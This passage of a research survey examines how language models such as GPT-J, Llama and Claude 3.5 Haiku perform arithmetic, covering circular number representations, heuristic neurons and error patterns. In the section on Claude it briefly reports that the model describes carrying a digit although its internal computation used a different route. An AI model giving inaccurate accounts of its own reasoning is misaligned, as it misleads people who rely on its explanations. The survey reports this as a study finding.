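| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did much better than the polynomial, so the periods matter. It also did better than PCA, even though PCA captures the most variation possible with nine directions. The helix stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting it, so its success was not merely due to flexibility.

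On the last three tasks, however, the helix did worse than PCA, and for division it did no better than the polynomial. The helix misses something the model uses even to solve $x - a = 0$, which only requires repeating $a$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations probably have further structure, but that GPT-J does use the helix for addition. Removing the helix from the model's state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

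They also traced the helices through GPT-J's 28 layers. For 47 + 85, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for 47 and 85 to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for 132. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, helped by a few later attention heads, translate that helix into a high score for the token "132". Twenty of the 448 attention heads and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for most of the effect.

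The evidence for these roles comes from the outputs and inputs of the MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the outputs look more and more like the helix for the sum, and they affect the answer mainly through later components. At some layers, this helix reproduces the state at the last token better than 27 PCA directions do. Before layer 19, the inputs to the most important neurons depend mainly on the two separate numbers, and from layer 19 on they depend mainly on the sum.

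### How the MLPs combine two helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use trigonometric identities to combine two helices into one, but they could not isolate that computation. This gap is serious because the combining step distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Nikankin and colleagues interpret the neurons of the closely related Llama 3 8B as heuristics.

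*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap for Llama3.1-8B. It identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow on that group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum. Two neurons handle odd and even, and switching off only these shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, much as one would expect from the scores of 131 and 132.

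Llama's MLPs are also well suited to the identities, because each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. In questions about clock times, calendar months and weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one factor that depended on the starting point and another that depended on the interval. But in plain sums, both factors depended on both numbers in every neuron. Feucht and colleagues have therefore found where the model combines the numbers and on which circles, but they have not shown that it multiplies exactly the terms in the identities.

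It is also unclear whether the procedure works for larger numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the Llama circuit as "a truly general and reliable algorithm". The circuit is general in that it uses the same neurons for sums, months and hours, but the sums in these experiments used numbers no larger than 100. GPT-J's representations change abruptly between 99 and 100. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), accuracy still collapsed on additions with more digits, despite better representations of remainders. A model can therefore have suitable circles and still lack a procedure for longer numbers.

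### Computation without much hierarchy

The Clock is good evidence that these models compute sums, because a single rule describes how the state for the answer depends on the two numbers, and changing that state changes the answer. It is only weak evidence for the hierarchical account, because each circle gets its remainder directly from 47 and 85, without using another circle's result, and the model combines the remainders only at the end. GPT-J does build a helix for 132 before it produces the token "132", but that helix already represents the answer. It is not an intermediate result like the carry in column addition, which is needed to work out the tens digit.

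Feucht and colleagues found a hierarchy in questions like "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could rotate August by half a turn. When the researchers inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into another question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Inserting the state from a question about months into a sum made the model give the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

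Both predictions of the hierarchical account hold here, since the 14 appears before the month and changing it changes the month. The two steps can also fail separately. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, its inserted state still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the mistake was often in converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model does this conversion. The addition still happens largely within one MLP, on several circles in parallel.

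## The pattern-matching account inside language models

The neurons that add numbers on circles can be understood only as a group, because each contributes one arrow to a total. Nikankin and colleagues, who released their study in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, examined neurons one at a time to find which questions make each one fire. They found that most of the important neurons follow a short rule, such as firing when the result lies between 150 and 180. No other study gives such detailed evidence that a language model's answers come from many small rules.

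The study tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each question applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers from 0 to 300, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The Llama models answered 95% and 88% of the questions correctly, Pythia 43% and GPT-J 37%. On addition alone, GPT-J answered only 23% correctly, although it had done far better on Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums below 100. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

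### From a circuit to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by patching one component at a time and keeping those that changed the answer most. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90.

Three of the heads are used for all four operations. One copies the first number to the "=" sign, another the second number, and the third the operator. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers stopped earlier tokens from influencing the positions that these heads copy from. Each head therefore delivers information about a single token, and the model has to combine the numbers at the "=" sign. Linear probes support this, since they could read the correct answer accurately only at that position, and only from about layer 16. From that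 layer on, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs.

An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\text{output} = \sum_n s_n v_n$$

Here $s_n$ is how strongly neuron $n$ fires on the current question, and $v_n$ is a fixed vector. The neuron adds $s_n v_n$ to the residual stream. The logit lens can convert $v_n$ into token scores, which show which answers the neuron promotes. A researcher can therefore examine separately which questions make a neuron fire and which tokens it promotes. Training fixes both, so a neuron works rather like a memory entry that stores a pattern and a response.

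When the researchers patched neurons individually, very few had much effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, and fixed the others at their average values. Each operation had its own set of 200 per layer, though the sets overlapped considerably.

This number is very small, but faithfulness is a lenient measure. A correct token that scores 19 when the top token scores 20 counts as 0.95 before rescaling, even though the model's answer is wrong. The number also depends on which neurons are counted. The digit circuits in the same model were far larger because Baeumel and colleagues did not select neurons by their effect on the answer.

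### How separate rules reach 158

In column subtraction, 226 − 68 requires borrowing. You can't take 8 from 6, so you borrow ten from the tens column, write 8, and reduce the tens digit by one. Judging from its neurons, Llama3-8B may have a way to get 158 without borrowing.

For the prompt "226-68=", the computation starts in the first MLP, which processes each number separately. One neuron there fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. The attention heads then copy the information about both numbers to the "=" sign. In layer 24, a neuron fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of tokens in that range, which include the correct answer, 158, but also 157 and 171.

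Other neurons have to narrow the choice. Suppose three of them favour results with a 5 in the tens place, results that end in 8, and even results, and each of the four neurons adds one point to every result it favours. Then 158 gets four points, 168 and 258 get three each, and 153 gets two. The right answer has the highest score even though no single neuron identifies it. In the real model, many more neurons take part and their contributions differ in size.

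Nikankin and colleagues call a rule of this kind a direct heuristic, because the neuron responds to both numbers and favours plausible results. A clear example is an addition neuron in the last layer that fires for sums around 250. The ten number tokens it favours most are 250 to 259.

An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers in the question, and the tokens it favours often have nothing to do with the answer. One neuron in layer 16 fires when a number in the question is below 100, yet its favoured tokens include 922, 169 and 873. Neurons in later layers presumably use its output. If so, the bag of heuristics is partly ordered, because an indirect heuristic has to act before the neurons that use it. This would be a weak form of hierarchy across layers, since the later neurons receive a feature of one number rather than an intermediate result such as a carry.

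The example also doesn't show whether the neuron in layer 24 helps to compute the result. To fire for results between 150 and 180, it needs information about the result, and the probes could already read the answer several layers earlier. The neuron might therefore respond to a result that the model has already computed, perhaps by rotation on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark's findings in GPT-J fit this possibility, because the most important neurons there depended mainly on the sum from layer 19 onwards. Some of the late rules may only translate an already computed answer into tokens.

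### Matching neurons to rules

A few striking neurons would prove little, so the researchers defined five types of heuristic and matched neurons to them automatically:

- **Range:** a number or the result lies in a certain interval.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units.
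- **Identical numbers:** both numbers are the same. One such neuron for subtraction favours the token "0".
- **Several results:** the result is one of two to four unrelated values. This type applies only to division.

To test whether a neuron follows a rule that covers, say, 1,000 of the possible questions, the method takes the 1,000 questions on which the neuron is most active. For direct heuristics, it takes those on which the neuron does most to raise the right answer's score. The neuron counts as a match if at least 60% of these questions fall under the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic. The rest had no pattern the researchers could recognise.

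Labels for narrow rules are much more convincing than labels for broad ones. About half of all questions begin with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to this property would still score around 50%, not far below the 60% threshold. For a rule that covers 5% of the questions, an unrelated neuron would score around 5% and would be very unlikely to reach 60% by accident. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent list of correct labels, so they chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

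The labels also help test the proposal that heuristics are really parts of digit circuits. Baeumel and colleagues suggest, for example, that a neuron for results with remainder 4 after division by 5 may simply be sensitive to the units digit, which must be 4 or 9. This explanation works for many of the rules, but not all. One subtraction neuron fires for results divisible by 8, and divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits of a three-digit number. This rule also doesn't match any of the circles in the helix, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

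### Switching the rules off

If these heuristics produce the answers, switching one off should impair the model's answers most on the questions it covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for each heuristic in Llama3-8B by setting all of that heuristic's neurons to zero. They compared the effect on 100 questions that the heuristic covers with the effect on 100 that it does not. For example, the heuristic "the first number is even" covers 226 − 68.

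Accuracy on covered questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95% to 66%. It fell less on other questions, as the pattern-matching account predicts. Nikankin and colleagues offer two reasons why the model still answered most covered questions correctly. Some heuristics do not activate on every question they should cover, and each question is also covered by several others, which still raise the right answer's score. Both reasons are plausible, but a model with a separate general procedure would also keep answering questions correctly after losing one set of neurons.

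In the other experiment, the researchers used the two numbers in a single question and its correct result to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The effect was strongest in the two Llama models.

This result is impressive as a prediction, because the researchers chose the neurons from the list of rules without first checking which ones mattered for that question. It shows that the labels carry real information about what the neurons do, but it is weaker evidence that the rules are the whole method. Neurons that match an applicable rule will usually be active on the question, while those in the comparison group will often be nearly inactive, and switching off an active neuron does more harm.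 Neurons that read out a sum computed on circles would also pass this test, provided each responded to a limited range of sums.

### Wrong answers and the history of the rules

The researchers also tested whether Llama3-8B gets some questions wrong because its bag contains too few rules for them. They counted the heuristic neurons associated with each of 50 questions that the model answered correctly and 50 that it answered wrongly. The wrongly answered questions had more such neurons on average.

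They then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's score. The total was only slightly lower for the questions the model got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristic neurons promote the right answer too weakly, either by not firing when they should or by giving the right token too little support.

This explanation is incomplete. A model picks the token with the highest score, so the right answer must outscore every rival. Many rules might favour 158, and the model could still answer 168 because slightly more rules favour that. Counting the rules for 158 or adding up their contributions to its score would not reveal this. The pattern-matching account predicts that the model will get some questions wrong, but these measurements are little help in predicting which ones.

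A bag of heuristics might also develop late in training and obscure an earlier method. To check, the researchers examined published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The final model's heuristics appeared gradually during training. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution. Other heuristics appeared and later disappeared, but they mattered less. At every stage, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied to a question reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. Nikankin and colleagues therefore found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, different method.

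This history differs from that of Nanda and colleagues' small network, which memorised its training examples for a long time before it learned a general procedure. But Pythia is poor at arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about models that learn to add reliably, which might have a different history. After training, it answers 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly. Its 75% score on division overstates its ability, because half of the division questions have the answer 0 after dropping the fractional part.

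### Between an algorithm and memorisation

Nikankin and colleagues place their finding "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorisation. They think the model memorises many rules during training and gets the right answer when enough of them agree.

They name two limitations. People chose the five types of heuristic from patterns they could recognise, and the model may organise its neurons in some other way. A label that fits a neuron could also describe only part of what it does, such as "range" for a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180. They suggest that a method for finding such categories without human choices would be an improvement.

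The other limitation is that all four models treat a number like 226 as a single token, whereas the methods people learn at school depend on separating its digits. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time might add differently. Baeumel and colleagues point out that such a model also faces a different task, because it only has to produce the next digit, while Llama 3 has to produce the whole answer at once. They did not look for heuristics in Gemma 2 9B, their digit-by-digit model, so it remains open whether Gemma also uses a bag of heuristics.

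### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is larger and more capable than GPT-J or Pythia, also seems to combine partial answers. Baeumel and colleagues note that it has separate pathways for the rough size of a result and for its last digit.

The evidence for these pathways concerns features, which are patterns of activity that a simplified stand-in for the model's MLPs learns to pick out. Features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude begins with features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other begins with features for a final 6 and a final 9, which activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. That feature then activates one for sums that end in 5.

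The model needs both paths to get the answer, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92, or 95. It does not need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the rough path estimates the sum of the full numbers. That estimate must be less than five away from the true sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a larger error would make the answer wrong by ten. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes carrying the 1.

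Interventions support the separation between the two paths. Suppressing the features for a final 6 shuts down the last-digit path but leaves the rough path mostly intact, while suppressing the features for approximate size disrupts the rough path and spares the last digit. The exact wrong answers are hard to interpret. With the final-6 features suppressed, the model answers 98, and the 8 might come from adding 9 to itself. But the same explanation would suggest 92, from 6 + 6, when the final-9 features are suppressed, and the model answers 91.

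The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. There is a mathematical reason for a network to have such entries. Suppose a unit adds up separate contributions $f(a)$ and $g(b)$ from the two numbers and fires when the total is above zero. Then:

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If the unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. A network of such units cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. It first has to detect particular combinations and then group those that give 5. The argument does not apply directly to Llama 3, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums.

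So even a network that adds by lookup may need intermediate results. Claude, for example, works out the last digit of the sum from the final digits of the two numbers, then uses it to choose the answer. This fits the hierarchical account's description of how an answer comes about, but each step is a memorised association, as in the pattern-matching account.

Claude also uses these associations outside ordinary sums. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, at a point where a period that began at minute 6 should last about 39 minutes and end at minute 45. It is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changes the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The rule covers only particular digits but applies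 in varied contexts, and the model must have some other way of recognising that a citation calls for addition.

Claude completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, an example that resembles the test case for the hierarchical account. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9 and, where the context indicates another step, also feed the 9 into the multiplication. This evidence comes from tracing a single prompt, so it suggests how a lookup can become a step in a longer calculation but does not show how often this happens.

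The stand-in for the MLPs also has errors, of about 22% in even the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the part of the MLPs' outputs that it fails to reproduce may include some of the model's method.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Claude uses one feature in several contexts, which raises the question of whether Llama's heuristic neurons are equally flexible. Nikankin and colleagues had tested them only on bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita compared such expressions with word problems and Python code in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They used Llama-3-8B and two smaller related models, with about three billion and one billion weights.

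The form of a question affects how accurately these models answer it. Of 2,520 multiplications with results below 1,000, Llama-3-8B answered 96.9% correctly when they were written as code, 75.4% as bare expressions and 65.3% as word problems. The model might use different neurons for each form, or use the same neurons less successfully for some forms than for others.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each form and looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included more, so the most important neurons are the most widely shared. For addition and subtraction, when each list had 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the neurons common to all three lists could almost match the full model's performance with the other MLP neurons in the later layers fixed at their averages.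 Switching off the shared neurons damaged performance quickly, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They also tried to repair wrong answers. For calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying from code or word problems to bare expressions corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Division gave mixed results. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

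Naganna and colleagues conclude that most such failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The high success rates are less surprising than they look, because neurons that respond to the result already reflect the right answer by the later layers of a successful attempt, so copying their activity largely copies the answer. The experiment shows that all three forms of question reach their answers through the same neurons, but not where the failed attempt first went wrong.

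Their labels for the neurons support this reading. They applied Nikankin and colleagues' method to the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B. For additions written as bare expressions, nearly four fifths of the labels described the result, such as its range or its digits, and about a fifth described the numbers being added. Neurons that respond to the result can serve any form of question, provided earlier layers have determined which numbers to combine and how. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the model determines the operation before it calculates.

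On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B had identical sets of heuristic types in all three forms, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. This is a strict test, because one neuron can have several types and a single difference counts as a failure. Naganna and colleagues also measured how far the sets overlapped between two forms, and the average was 0.75, well above chance. Some of the differences may come from neurons near the 60% threshold, which a small change in activity can push across it.

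## Signs of pattern matching in errors and in training

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the neurons of their most capable models, so much of the evidence for pattern matching comes from which questions a model gets right, what its wrong answers look like, and the order in which a network learns. This evidence is easy to overinterpret, because a network that computes intermediate results can still make mistakes, as people do in long division. A wrong answer is evidence against computation only if such a mistake would not also produce it.

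### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented long multiplication as a graph whose nodes are values and whose edges show which values are used to compute others. For 7 × 49, one node is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Another is 7 × 4 = 28. Adding the carry gives 34, so the answer is 343. Larger numbers produce wider and deeper graphs.

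At the time, ChatGPT answered 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications correctly and GPT-4 answered 59%. To see whether examples would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It then answered new questions of the same sizes almost perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. This still happened when they trained it to write out every step, and when they spent $50,000 training it far longer in the hope of the late improvement that Nanda and colleagues' small network showed.

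The researchers then took each value in the models' written steps, together with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often that piece of calculation occurred in the training examples. The pieces occurred much more often for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues inferred that transformers match parts of a problem to familiar parts of the graph and string them together, without learning a procedure that would also cover unfamiliar parts.

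That correlation is weak evidence of pattern matching. A network that computes also has to learn its basic steps from examples, and it would learn common steps best. Common pieces are probably also shorter and simpler, so they leave less room for error. The collapse in accuracy on larger numbers is harder to attribute to occasional errors in individual steps, since a few extra steps should lower accuracy gradually. But a network might compute answers at the sizes it was trained on and be unable to line up extra digits.

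In the written steps, more values were usually wrong because of an earlier mistake than because of a mistake in their own step. Dziri and colleagues read this as a failure to combine steps, but a network that computes and sometimes slips would show the same pattern, because it would carry each slip forward correctly. Faulty steps alongside correct answers cast more doubt on the idea that the model followed its own working. Among correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not in the training examples, 82.3% came with at least one faulty step. The researchers suspect that the model remembered these answers from its original training. But there are 810,000 such multiplications, so it can hardly have memorised most of them, and it may instead have worked out some answers internally while writing faulty steps.

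Even when the models' answers were wrong, the first and last digits were often right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends largely on their first digits. The models learned both shortcuts. However, a person who makes mistakes in long multiplication also usually gets the last digit right, because it takes one step, and the first digit right, because small errors in the lower digits seldom change it.

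### How well newer models calculate

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, especially when they can reason before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
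|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |

These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any reasoning, but five-digit ones are still too hard for frontier models to solve that way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models scored above 50% on numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models did far worse once numbers reached four digits, and every model failed at fifteen.

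Addition also becomes unreliable when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program and failed only when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

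A decline in accuracy with length fits both accounts. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the product of the total number of digits and the number of non-zero digits predicts accuracy well. This product roughly measures the work in long multiplication, where zeros save effort, so the result is what we would expect from a network that carries out the steps and sometimes makes mistakes. But round numbers are probably also more common in text, so a pattern-matching network might be more accurate on them too.

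### A definition that says where pattern matching stops

Dziri and colleagues had no exact way to predict which new questions a pattern matcher should be able to answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two pieces of input functionally equivalent if the pieces have appeared in the same context and always led to the same output there. A learner that relies on pattern matching can swap only such pieces.

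Suppose a learner knows only these four examples and has no idea what the signs mean:

- (3 + 4) × 2 = 14
- (5 + 2) × 2 = 14
- (3 + 4) × 5 = 35
- (6 + 1) × 9 = 63

The learner has seen both "3 + 4" and "5 + 2" followed by "× 2", with the same answer. It can therefore swap them in the third example and correctly answer (5 + 2) × 5, which is new to it. It can't do the same for (6 + 1) × 5, because it has never seen "6 + 1" in the same context as another pair. Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs that a learner can reach by such swaps its coverage. The problem (6 + 1) × 5 is outside this learner's coverage, though anyone who can add would find it no harder than the others.

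One shared context may be a coincidence, so the definition includes a number $k$, the number of shared contexts a learner requires before it treats two pieces as equivalent. The main quantitative result concerns tasks with two steps, in which the first two inputs determine an intermediate value, and this value and a third input determine the output. If there are $n$ possible symbols, the number of training examples needed to cover all new combinations of familiar steps grows roughly as

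$$N \propto n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. Transformers trained on such tasks had a measured exponent of 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore required nearly five times as many examples. Transformers with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights had about the same exponent, so making the network larger didn't remove the need for more data.

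The steps in these experiments were random tables, not arithmetic, so the networks couldn't use regularities such as 3 + 4 = 4 + 3. This also limits what can be concluded from their failures. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in fifty, but even a network that computed flawlessly would have to guess a random table entry it had never seen. The answers to real sums, however, follow from a rule. If a model reliably answers sums outside its coverage, it must be using something beyond pattern matching in this sense, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition or that the same operation applies at every step.

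The definition also allows for intermediate results. When the networks succeeded, they represented pairs with the same intermediate value in nearly the same way, and causal tests indicated that they used these representations. A network can be a pattern matcher by this definition and still be hierarchical inside, because the definition concerns which inputs it can handle, not how it is organised.

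Some tasks prevented the networks from forming such shared representations. In (3 + 4) × 5 + 4 = 39, for example, the second number is used twice, so replacing 3 + 4 with 5 + 2 also changes the final 4 to a 2, and the answer becomes 37. Pairs with the same sum are therefore not interchangeable. On random tasks with this structure, networks struggled even when their training included nearly every combination. After 36,000 passes through the data, one reached 96% accuracy but still had no single representation of the intermediate value. Long multiplication has a similar structure, because each digit contributes to several partial products.

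### Learning the leading digit first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) followed small transformers through training. Their main network, with about ten million weights, was trained on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each digit was a separate token. As training went on, the network learned to predict the thousands digit, then the hundreds, then the tens and finally the units.

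The researchers reversed the answers, so that 1740 became 0471, to test whether the network learned the thousands digit first only because it had to write that digit first. The network could now write the units first, as in column addition, and use the lower digits to work out each carry. It still learned the thousands digit first, and it took longer to learn the task. Larger networks showed the same order, as did Pythia-1B, a language model they trained further on these sums.

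Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the first number has a large hundreds digit, the sum is more likely to have a large thousands digit, so a network can learn something from that digit alone. But knowing that the first number ends in 3 doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, which is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, depending on the other three numbers.

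That changes once you know the carry. Suppose the units column passes on a carry of 3, so its four digits add up to at least 30. If one of them is 3, the other three must all be 9 and the sum ends in 0, whereas if one is 9, the sum can end in anything from 0 to 6. A network that has learned something about the carry from the higher digits can therefore find a pattern in the lower ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the main drops in the network's error came as its predictions began to reflect these dependencies, one digit at a time.

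They also tested the explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn any of the lower digits. The same thing happened when they left the answers correct but ignored the network's errors on the thousands digit, so the random labels did not cause the failure. Randomising the units digit did not stop the network from learning the higher digits. This is good evidence that the network relied on the higher digits to learn the lower ones.

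The network's wrong answers clustered around the right one in roughly a bell curve. The spread shrank during training, from hundreds to within about 20. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an approximation that gradually becomes more precise. But a network that computed a total with some noise would produce the same curve. The order in which a network learns digits may also differ from the order in which it later computes them.

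The trained networks also did well on sums chosen to be difficult. When every column produced the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999, accuracy was 99.99% for two numbers and 95.17% for four. The researchers had selected networks that scored above 97% on ordinary sums, so the loss was small. A network relying on crude correlations should have lost more accuracy, though more carries also give a network that computes the sum more chances to make an error.

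When multiplying numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the network learned the answer's digits in a different order, starting from both ends at once. This order fits the shortcuts that Dziri and colleagues found.

The clearest sign of pattern matching in the study comes from sorting rather than addition. A network trained to put four numbers in order sometimes mixed up their digits, for example by swapping the last digits of two numbers. The standard procedure for comparing 6589 and 6682 is to read from the left and stop at the first digits that differ, the 5 and the 6 in the hundreds place. The last digits, 9 and 2, are in the opposite order, but they don't affect the result. The network made mixing errors in 6.63% of cases when the last digits conflicted with the deciding digits, compared with 3.61% when they agreed. Random slips in the standard procedure would not depend on digits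 that the procedure never reaches.

Zhao and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in ten open language models by inserting as many as six extra purchases into school word problems. All ten became less accurate as the list grew, often because they left out a purchase or counted one twice. People also make these mistakes when adding up a long list, so the result does little to show which account is right.

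### Wrong digits instead of near misses

Fully trained language models often make a different kind of error. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o showed a similar tendency on sums of twenty numbers.

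Levy and Geva illustrate this with 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. The model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834, which are closer in value. They argue that a model adding whole quantities with some noise would make small errors in either direction, so Llama probably represents each digit separately. Probes that assumed base 10 supported this, recovering all the digits of a number with 91% accuracy.

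They also altered Llama's internal representation of a single digit while it processed a question such as "375 + 0 =", for example changing the tens digit so that the number should become 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer only 10 to 15% of the time, depending on which digit they changed, but about half of its answers were close to it. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, though the model probably stores the number in other ways too.

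The difference from Zhao and colleagues' bell curve may come from how the models learned. They trained their network only on sums, with one digit per token, and measured its errors while it was still learning the lower digits, when errors confined to the last digit or two are necessarily small. Llama learned from ordinary text and does not split these numbers into digits.

An error in a single digit isn't evidence against computation. If someone adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 in columns carries 1 instead of 2 from the units, they get 823. An answer of 633 is harder to explain this way, since forgetting the carry into the hundreds gives 733, but a slip in adding the hundreds column could produce it. A bag of heuristics could also get the last digit right and the tens wrong. So could an imprecise Clock, as in GPT-J's errors of exactly ten.

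Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in very long sums, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places, as if it had misaligned the columns. In the other, which they call a close carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These carry errors seem to occur largely independently of one another, as occasional slips in a repeated procedure would.

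Oddly, though, carries fail mainly when a column adds up to 9 or 10. Someone who has worked out that a column makes 10 knows there is a carry just as surely as if it made 17. The models might be estimating the size of a column instead of adding it exactly. But a slip of one in adding the column would also turn 9 into 10, and Bie and colleagues count 30 as a close carry error for 10 + 19 whether or not the model estimated anything.

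*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes a related explanation by Wen and colleagues, who studied sums of ten-digit numbers. In 47 + 85, the units add up to 12, or 1.2 tens, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If a network represents this 1.2 with a little noise, the carry will still be right. But when the units add up to 9 or 10, the same noise could easily push 0.9 or 1.0 to the wrong side of 1. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster near such boundaries. On this explanation, a network computes a carry, as the hierarchical account requires, but only approximately.

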